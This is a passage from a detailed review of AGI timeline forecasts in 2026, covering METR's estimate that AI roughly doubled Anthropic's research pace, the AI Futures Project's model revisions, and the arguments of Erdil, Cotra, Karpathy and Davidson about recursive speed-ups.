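*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same figures for the last two rows. METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. The 1.4 figure deserves more attention than it got, because a forecast of AGI concerns the whole field, not only Anthropic.

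METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen only about 20% without AI.

The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz says that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one, and a one-off jump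 is weak evidence about the years ahead.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR included a table showing which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

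Outsiders can examine the AECI graph but not the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted those reasons and a wide range of other evidence for acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but that analysis is missing too, according to Mowshowitz. These two findings matter most for forecasts because they bear on whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. Even the full evidence might not settle that question. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that it and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine them. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

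Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

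### Research tasks at OpenAI

Two weeks later, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The results varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of the time at writing the complex code that serves models to users. Unlike METR's tasks, these came up in the company's research.

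Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used this report and similar data from Google to argue that forecasters have put far too much weight on time horizons. He extended METR's trend using the Epoch Capabilities Index and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. This is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work, which implies that the estimate is about 12 minutes. Comparing the same models on both sides is fairer and reduces the gap to a factor of 33.

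The choice of the 80% level also widens the gap. OpenAI's agents succeeded on almost half of the tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably near that range, more than ten times as long as their 80% horizon. In terms of METR's curve, b is low, as one would expect if some short jobs fail because of the kind of work rather than its length. Naam acknowledges other objections, including that some assigned tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be ahead. Even so, a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not imply two days of dependable office work.

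### Self-reported gains and experiments

Staff at AI companies report very large productivity gains. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says its engineers each added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the extra code should still make researchers more than twice as productive if it is as good as the old code, but some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic's staff had earlier estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, and judged that very unlikely. According to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a roughly twelvefold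 gain by November.

A twelvefold gain for researchers could be consistent with a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra argues that models improve both through better methods, at a rate s, and through more computing power, at a rate c. If c stays the same, doubling the total s + c requires methods to improve at a rate of 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times the old rate. If c is between half of s and all of it, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, the gain in labor has to be the square of the gain in methods. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for methods, which gives 4 to 9 for labor, and then raises it to about 10 because the easy ideas run out sooner. She calls the result very uncertain, and since the calculation starts from METR's doubling, it isn't separate evidence for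 that doubling.

Surveys of staff are also weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticized the company's survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

An experiment would be better, and METR has tried two. The first used data from February to June 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR began the second in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called its results unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would understate the gain. METR had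 also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR (2026) is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, along with data on how developers use AI in their ordinary work.

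## Forecasts calculated from models

METR's measurements describe what AI can do today. To forecast a date from them, a forecaster has to assume how fast the numbers will grow and what level they must reach. AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, has put its assumptions into a public model, and anyone can change them on its website to see how the dates change. Two of the three revisions that Schwarz names for early 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, came from this model.

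The team forecasts several milestones. The automated coder can take over a company's programming. The superhuman coder, a milestone the team used in April 2025, is similar but somewhat harder to reach. A superhuman AI researcher must also match the world's best research team at choosing what to study, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Top-expert-dominating AI, which is what Kokotajlo and Lifland mean by "AGI", does as well as leading experts at virtually all mental work.

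### The record from April 2025 to November 2026

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing *AI 2027*. That median had been 2027 since December 2022. Kokotajlo moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic had persuaded him there would be a delay between AI mastering research tests and AI doing the real work.

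The team left the story in 2027 anyway. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that changing the date would have been annoying. He suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast". The other team members, including Thomas Larsen, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team's January, April and August 2026 updates give dates for Kokotajlo and Lifland but not for Larsen. The August update also gives dates for their colleague Brendan Halstead.

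The table gives medians, with the milestone each time. A dash means no dated forecast.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030; AGI: 2031 | Superhuman coder: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2032 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI: end of 2029 | AGI: 2033 | Over 95% of remote jobs: about mid-2029 | – |
| November 2025 | AGI: around 2030 | AGI: 2035 | – | – |
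| January 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029; AGI: December 2030 | Automated coder: early 2032; AGI: January 2035 | AGI: end of 2029 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028; AGI: about mid-2029 | Automated coder: mid-2030; AGI: about mid-2033 | – | Superhuman coder: 2031 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: November 2027; superhuman AI researcher: about the end of 2028 | Automated coder: January 2030 | – | – |
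| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: during 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: during 2027 | – | – |

The AGI dates for April 2026 are approximate, because AI Futures Project wrote only that both men's medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. Jurkovic's figures for the superhuman coder and AGI are those FutureSearch reports.

Both men's recorded forecasts go back further than Schwarz's chart. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November, so his largest recent revision came more than two years before ChatGPT. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022 and 2038 in January 2024. The chart puts his median in the mid-2040s in 2023, which fits between the last two figures.

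FutureSearch adapted the same models in April 2025 and still got a much later date, 2032, for the superhuman coder. It gave three reasons, which were research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention, and argued the second in most detail. The scenario requires at least one leading company to spend most of its resources on AI for internal use, and OpenAI, then the obvious candidate, was talking mostly about consumer revenue. Six months later, FutureSearch thought only Anthropic was pushing hard to speed up its research with coding agents. It took this as evidence of slower progress, because Anthropic was also the company most likely to stop at a given level of risk.

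By April 2026, friction with government had appeared. The US defense secretary had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute, and a federal judge had blocked the label. Schwarz still believed all three obstacles existed, but he had begun to doubt that they would slow development much, and moved the date by only a year, to 2031. METR's November findings bear directly on the commercial argument because the acceleration appeared at the one company FutureSearch had described as trying to achieve it.

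### Did Kokotajlo move AGI to 2034?

News reports often say or imply that Kokotajlo now expects AGI, or superintelligence, in 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, for example, quotes his remark that things "seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The article then puts autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence closer to 2034.

Kokotajlo's November 2025 post gave a date of "around 2030". His AGI median that winter was December 2030. No median in his record since November 2020 is later than that, so the claim about AGI is wrong.

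The 2034 figure most likely came from the new model's website. When the articles appeared, the site opened with dates calculated from Lifland's inputs. AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian, The Independent and others had presented those dates as Kokotajlo's view. The team has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

The site calculated the displayed date by setting every input to its middle value and running the model once, so even Lifland's displayed date was not his median. Finding a median requires running the model many times, with inputs drawn at random from the forecaster's ranges, and taking the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. AI Futures Project says the two methods sometimes give quite different answers. Lifland then adjusts the result for things the model leaves out.

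### From a time horizon to a date

The team's main method until August 2026 started from METR's time horizon. In its simplest form it needs three numbers: the current horizon, the time it takes to double, and the horizon that AI would need in order to replace human programmers. Then

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose that in April 2026 the best AI had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours. A requirement of three years is then 6,000 hours, or 4,000 times that horizon. The horizon would have to double about twelve times, since twelve doublings multiply it by 4,096.

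| Required 80% horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.0 | October 2031 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.0 | April 2030 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 10.4 | Autumn 2029 |

The changes from row to row are the ones Kokotajlo made in April 2026. He cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR's revised trend was faster and new models had kept up with it. (Lifland chose 4.5.) He also cut the requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In this example, the faster doubling brings the date forward by 18 months and the lower requirement by only six. The current horizon matters even less. If METR had overestimated it twofold, AI would need one more doubling, which takes four months.

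Kokotajlo's published date for the automated coder was mid-2028, more than a year earlier than the date in the last row of the table. The full model gives an earlier date because it assumes that growth is faster than exponential and that AI speeds up AI research before the automated coder arrives.

If growth is faster than exponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less than the last (the 10% is invented). The one-year requirement is then met in mid-2028, which happens to be Kokotajlo's date. With 5% it is met in early 2029, and with 15% in early 2028. The choice of requirement also matters much less under this assumption, since returning to the three-year requirement in the 10% case adds only about two months. The doubling times in that case never add up to more than 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite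 in August 2029.

A reader of AI Futures Project's blog objected to the assumption of an infinite horizon, saying that exponential growth is far more common in the world. The team agreed in general but defended the assumption for time horizons with a simple picture. In it, a person's and an AI's performance on a task are straight lines that rise with the time spent. The AI starts higher, because it can produce something decent at once, but the person's line is steeper. The horizon is the time at which the lines cross. If the AI starts one unit ahead and the person gains half a unit more per hour, they cross after two hours. If the person's advantage falls to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 units per hour, the crossing moves to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 hours. At zero, the lines never cross, so the AI stays ahead at every length of task and its horizon is infinite.

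So steady improvement in the AI's ability to make use of time would produce a horizon that grows faster and faster. This picture gives a good reason to think the horizon has to bend upwards at some point if AI is to match people on tasks of every length. It doesn't show when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the forecast date depends on both.

A pseudonymous critic had criticized the April 2025 version of the model part by part, including this assumption. The team agreed that a graph it had posted was not typical of the model's output, and that its forecast for a set of machine-learning research tests didn't fit well with its forecast for time horizons. It also dropped one of its arguments for faster growth, which concerned the difference between companies' public and internal systems. The team paid the critic $500 under its program that rewards people for finding mistakes, but it still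 treated faster-than-exponential growth as possible.

### Speed-ups before full automation

In the model, AI can also speed up AI research before it is able to take over that research. The model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computing power, effective compute doubles. As AI takes over more of the coding, better methods arrive sooner, so effective compute and the abilities that depend on it grow faster.

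Forecast dates depend heavily on how large this effect is in the early years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the April model had. This was the team's largest move to later dates, and they attributed much of it to assuming smaller speed-ups before full automation. That assumption looked too cautious less than a year later, when METR reported a speed-up at Anthropic far larger than the model had led anyone to expect.

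The forecasters adjust the model's results using their own judgment. In January 2026 Lifland put his date for the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's, in part because the previous model had turned out to have mistakes. He put his date for AGI about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. Each adjustment is about as large as his whole revision that April, which reflected a quarter's worth of new data.

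### Uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the team no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists two "huge weaknesses" of the method. The first is that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second is that people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially horizons will grow.

The team's preferred alternative uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The simple version of the method assumes that the gain, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, and a required uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

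The doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's longer trend. Kokotajlo raised it to 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgment he respects, believed growth was slower.

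The team concedes that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but replies that this bias would have to be growing quickly to distort the doubling time. That is right about the growth rate, but the forecast also depends on the starting value. METR's second experiment with developers, which METR called unreliable, gave uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. With his other inputs unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2 moves the date from May 2028 to May 2029, and 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

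The method does much better on the requirement. In the full model, an automated coder's uplift is 32 instead of 20, and using that figure adds less than four months to the forecast. With time horizons, the forecasters disagreed about whether a finite requirement exists.

Another method uses the leading AI developer's annual revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and the team accounts for these factors only by intuition.

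For Kokotajlo, the three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland did see the simple uplift method's results before he settled on his inputs for it.

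The three forecasters also used the same model, and their medians for the automated coder were only about two years apart, but their ranges differed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland therefore gave a 10% chance to a wait of more than four decades, which the medians alone don't show.

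### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, these forecasts were out of date. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so the team estimated that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level.

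Lifland and colleagues found that the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the team also reconstructed the course of *AI 2027* and found that the scenario doesn't reach 1.7 until about April 2027. On this one measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario, which the team had judged too fast in August.

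The team then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on uplift | July or December 2027 |
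| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method gives September instead of July when it allows for uncertainty in its inputs. It assumes no further acceleration, so its date reflects only the speedup that has already happened. The fourth method's result depends on whether one believes the staff's reports of past uplift or assumes no meaningful automation a year earlier. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep speeding up its own development through better software without needing many more chips.

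For the last method, the team ran its existing model many times with random inputs, kept the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, and looked at when those runs reached a superhuman AI researcher. Half had done so by February 2027. In the typical run they kept, AI's research judgment already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the speed-up then grew more slowly between May and November than in most of the runs kept before.

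February 2027 is the least reliable date. The filter treats 1.7 as a known value, but METR said that a total pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it. If the total pace were 1.3, AI's part would be only about 1.24. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the rare runs may have been right, but the model may also be wrong in a way that no choice of inputs can fix. The team looked for such a mistake but could not reach a strong conclusion.

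The methods also share much of their evidence. At least four of the six use data about Anthropic, and several depend on what its staff say about their own productivity. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff are too optimistic, the dates from those methods would all be too early.

After weighing the results, all of the update's authors expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Lifland's median for the automated coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030, so his date for the researcher must have moved at least two years earlier. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned of possible modeling errors but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

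### Objections to a date of 2027

Much now depends on the 1.7, and therefore on the 80% share of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. According to 凤凰网, AI Futures Project acknowledged that much less public evidence supports these two figures than the 1.9.

The economist-style arithmetic in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) weakens the estimate of the share most. Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later grew uncomfortable with them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a major cause, but it didn't rule out computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power to experiment with. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would by itself raise the pace of progress to 1.24 times normal.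 If the effects multiply, that leaves a factor of about 1.5, instead of 1.9, to be explained by AI and everything else.

Tadepalli also doubts the large uplifts that Anthropic's staff report. To attribute most of the acceleration to AI, Tadepalli had earlier assumed that AI made each researcher seven times faster. In the same model, a company with that uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, and few researchers would say this describes their workplace. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would raise overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

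The comparison is useful but probably too harsh. OpenAI asked how the latest AI compared with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributes. OpenAI may also get less from its models than Anthropic does. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be a little higher than 12%. Lifland and colleagues had already warned that self-reports may be too optimistic, but their method that uses them most directly gives the latest date in the table. The filtered model relies on self-reports less directly, through the staff surveys that helped set its uplift inputs. It also uses the 80% figure, so more computing power for experiments would weaken it too.

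Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind's progress is a further difficulty for the idea that AI's help with research now decides who is ahead. Google DeepMind's results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic, yet its newest public models have almost caught up. Tadepalli acknowledges that Google may still be behind on internal models.

The last objection concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. The AI Futures Model treats this step as more AI research, which a superhuman researcher would do quickly. People who expect AGI later usually dispute this, because AI may need data from fields where results are slow to arrive or hard to judge. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. The update allows for a delay between the two milestones, giving top-expert-dominating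 AI only a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. But a reader who thinks the step could take a decade can accept all of METR's findings and still expect AGI in the late 2030s.

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people were updating because they had earlier failed to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their internal progress, and that some overcorrected and began to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

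## Forecasts by independent researchers

Researchers outside AI Futures Project also revised their dates in November 2026, and the arguments they gave go back at least three years. The best record of the earlier debate is *AI Timelines*, a written discussion between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil from November 2023. Each forecast the year in which AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years away (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063). Loose definitions can't explain much of that gap, since all three were forecasting the same milestone.

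### Why three forecasters differed by decades

Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the same kind of model. It estimates how much computing power developers would need to train an AI that could do the work, and when they will have that much. It treats better methods as reducing the amount needed.

Kokotajlo thought the amount was a few orders of magnitude lower, partly because of how he expected AI to learn long tasks. Feedback may take less than a second when balancing a broom, but years when running a company. If AI needs a lot of practice on tasks with slow feedback, training it will be enormously expensive. Kokotajlo guessed that 100 trillion short examples would be enough if developers added 100 million long ones, each lasting about twelve days.

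By 2023 Cotra agreed with him about this, but she expected more trouble making the systems work. Models were bad at learning from examples in their instructions and didn't seem to be improving much at it. They were also easy to trick. Useful products had arrived about two years later than she had pictured. Kokotajlo conceded the point about products. He had assumed that at least one company would take the fastest route to AGI "with gusto", and none had, but he thought this had delayed AGI by only a few years.

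Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about whether transformative AI would arrive before scaling got harder. In 2023 developers could still scale up quickly by buying more of the chips on sale, but within a few years they would need the chip industry itself to expand, which takes longer. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before then, while Cotra thought it would probably arrive afterwards, so her forecast was spread over many more years.

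Erdil, then at Epoch AI, accepted more of this than his date suggests. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would look back and say a model of this kind had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. But if more computing power didn't lead to AGI, he saw no other clear route, and in that case he assumed the long wait that is normal for a technology nobody has a concrete plan to build.

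Suppose Erdil's forecast gave an 85% chance by 2063 if the model was right (the figure is invented). That half of his forecast contributes 42.5 percentage points to his total. To reach 50%, the other half has to contribute 7.5, which means only a 15% chance by 2063 if the model is wrong. So most of the 27-year gap between Cotra's and Erdil's forecasts came from doubt about whether the method worked at all, and little came from different views about chips.

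Erdil also distrusted arguments with wild conclusions, and he thought Kokotajlo had left almost no room for things to go wrong. Kokotajlo replied that nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in chips, just because projects tend to overrun. All three forecasters agreed that they would move their forecasts substantially earlier if an AI trained on one genre of video game could very quickly learn another.

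A commenter on *AI Timelines* judged that progress in 2024 had been much faster than in Erdil's median scenario and somewhat slower than Kokotajlo seemed to expect. The commenter's own forecast had moved to about halfway between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's on a logarithmic scale, or roughly seven years after the discussion.

### Why better software might not be enough

In April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu explained their later dates on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Erdil expected a complete substitute for remote workers in about 2045, and Besiroglu expected one somewhat sooner. Besiroglu said that talk of an "intelligence explosion" was like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered enormously, but growth also depended on many other changes at the time. On this view, shortages of other things, such as chips, energy and experience of real work, would soon limit the effect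 of a sudden supply of machine intelligence.

That spring Erdil also tried to quantify the scale of the task. Jobs that people can do remotely pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, by his estimate, $20 trillion worldwide. He then calculated that the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing by the same percentage each year, which he considered unrealistic because it allowed for no slowdown. But since early 2023, Nvidia's annual revenue had been rising steadily by $20 billion every quarter. At that rate, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion.

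The two answers are so far apart that the method can't settle much, and Nvidia's sales have since grown well beyond the straight line. The threshold is also crude, because AI could be able to do a job long before employers pay for the chips to do it everywhere, and the 2023 question concerned only ability. The calculation works better as an argument about how long the economy would take to change than as a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

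By November 2026, Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind. He discussed the subject with Kokotajlo again in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil said their main disagreement was about a "software-only singularity", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that ten years of progress might take six months, even though the supply of chips and real-world data hardly changes. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, because he doesn't think the evidence supports more. Kokotajlo gives it over 50%. He expects today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people, to "melt away" once AI has taken over the research.

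Erdil, often cited as the forecaster who expects AGI late, now has a median of 2040 for full automation. That is 23 years earlier than the date he gave in 2023, even though the new milestone is at least as hard. He also gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel had planned a debate but found that they agreed on more than he expected. Both thought even the lower probability was high enough to need serious planning.

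One of Erdil's predictions for 2027 is that AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store. If it does this by learning unfamiliar games quickly, that will be the evidence all three forecasters asked for in 2023.

### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy's argument was about reliability. When Patel asked him in October 2025 what would take a decade, he answered "Actually making it work", as FutureSearch quotes him. He meant agents that a company could treat like an employee or an intern. Agents at the time didn't remember what they had learned from one job to the next and weren't good enough at using a computer.

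He drew on his experience leading Tesla's work on self-driving cars. A demonstration that works 90% of the time comes early, but getting to 99% takes about as much work again, as does getting from there to 99.9%. If each step takes two years (an invented figure), a system that works 90% of the time needs eight more years to reach 99.999%. The wait therefore depends on how reliable a worker has to be, which varies a great deal between jobs. For example, a driver can't try again after a mistake the way a programmer can rerun code.

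FutureSearch thought Karpathy's argument for later dates was better than its own, at least for readers who know AI well. He made it before the release of the models that changed so many forecasts in 2026. He had found coding agents of little use for unusual projects, but their coding has improved a great deal since. His point about reliability has held up better. A year after he spoke, OpenAI's agents still failed at three quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models.

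### Cotra's habit of guessing too late

Cotra's first well-known forecast was in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. It concerned transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave a 10% chance of it by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. Her 2023 forecast of about 2036 was for a different milestone, AI that can do remote jobs.

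She said in the 2023 discussion that Kokotajlo and a few others had been more right than she was in 2020 about how developers would build advanced AI and how fast it would improve. But in 2020 she had also expected more powerful products by 2023 than companies released.

In October 2025 Cotra told Wiblin that AI might be approaching the point where it automates AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. In January 2026 she guessed that the best model's 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later she thought that guess was much too low, and wrote the post about having underestimated AI again. Even so, she came third of 421 people in a survey that asked for predictions about AI in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Wildeford came 14th.

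By February, Cotra thought the date of AGI had become less useful to argue about. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) observed that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect AGI within ten years or even five, but expect it to change the physical world very slowly. She proposed supposing that in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers, and asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft would then make in each calendar year. People who agree on the date of AGI can give enormously different answers to that question.

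### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

In a post of 6 November 2026, Cotra responded to METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which she considered the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She had calculated that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. She compared this to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She argued that hiring couldn't achieve the same thing, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one.

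The short date comes from the next step in her argument, a feedback loop in which better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones. If today's researchers do in a month what used to take a year, the next models should shorten that further. She writes that, extended naively, this leads to superintelligence within a year.

An example with invented numbers helps show how one doubling of the pace of progress can quickly lead to a very large increase. Suppose the pace is now twice the old one, and each further doubling requires as much progress as one year at the old pace would bring. The first further doubling then takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. Any number of further doublings would fit into twelve months.

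The result depends heavily on the word "fixed". The table shows what happens if each doubling takes more progress than the last.

| Progress needed for each doubling of the pace | First wait | Second wait | Third wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same every time | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Twice as much as the last | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Three times as much as the last | 6 months | 9 months | 13.5 months |

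In the last row, the acceleration is already decreasing, but the pace still reaches 16 times the old one in under two and a half years. A single measurement of the pace isn't enough to distinguish the three rows, because they all start at the same point.

Cotra's point that easy ideas run out is a reason to doubt the first row, because AI would then have to keep making researchers more productive just to hold the new pace. She presents the one-year date as the result if acceleration compounds, and never calls it her median. She also says she hadn't seen METR's unredacted report and was speaking only for herself.

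Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, repeats the argument for a general audience, with the pace rising to two, then four, then eight times the old one. Citing an extrapolation on Todd's blog, Linch adds that superhuman AI could still arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 if the doubling was a single jump. On those figures, compounding brings the earliest plausible date forward by only a year or two.

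### Does the acceleration reinforce itself?

Tom Davidson built the model that Cotra and Kokotajlo were using in 2023. His *Updates from METR report* (2026) separates two claims that people often conflate: that AI will soon take over AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He became much more confident of the first and moderately more confident of the second.

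He divides the feedback loop into three links. Better models have to supply more research labor, the extra labor has to produce more research in total, and the extra research has to produce better models. METR's findings made him think the first link was much stronger than he had believed.

Davidson changed his mind less about the second. Some economists had argued that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up. A doubled pace rules out the strongest versions of that view, but not a shortage that begins to matter later, which he had always found more plausible. Some improvements may also appear only when developers train much larger models, which requires chips that better software can't supply.

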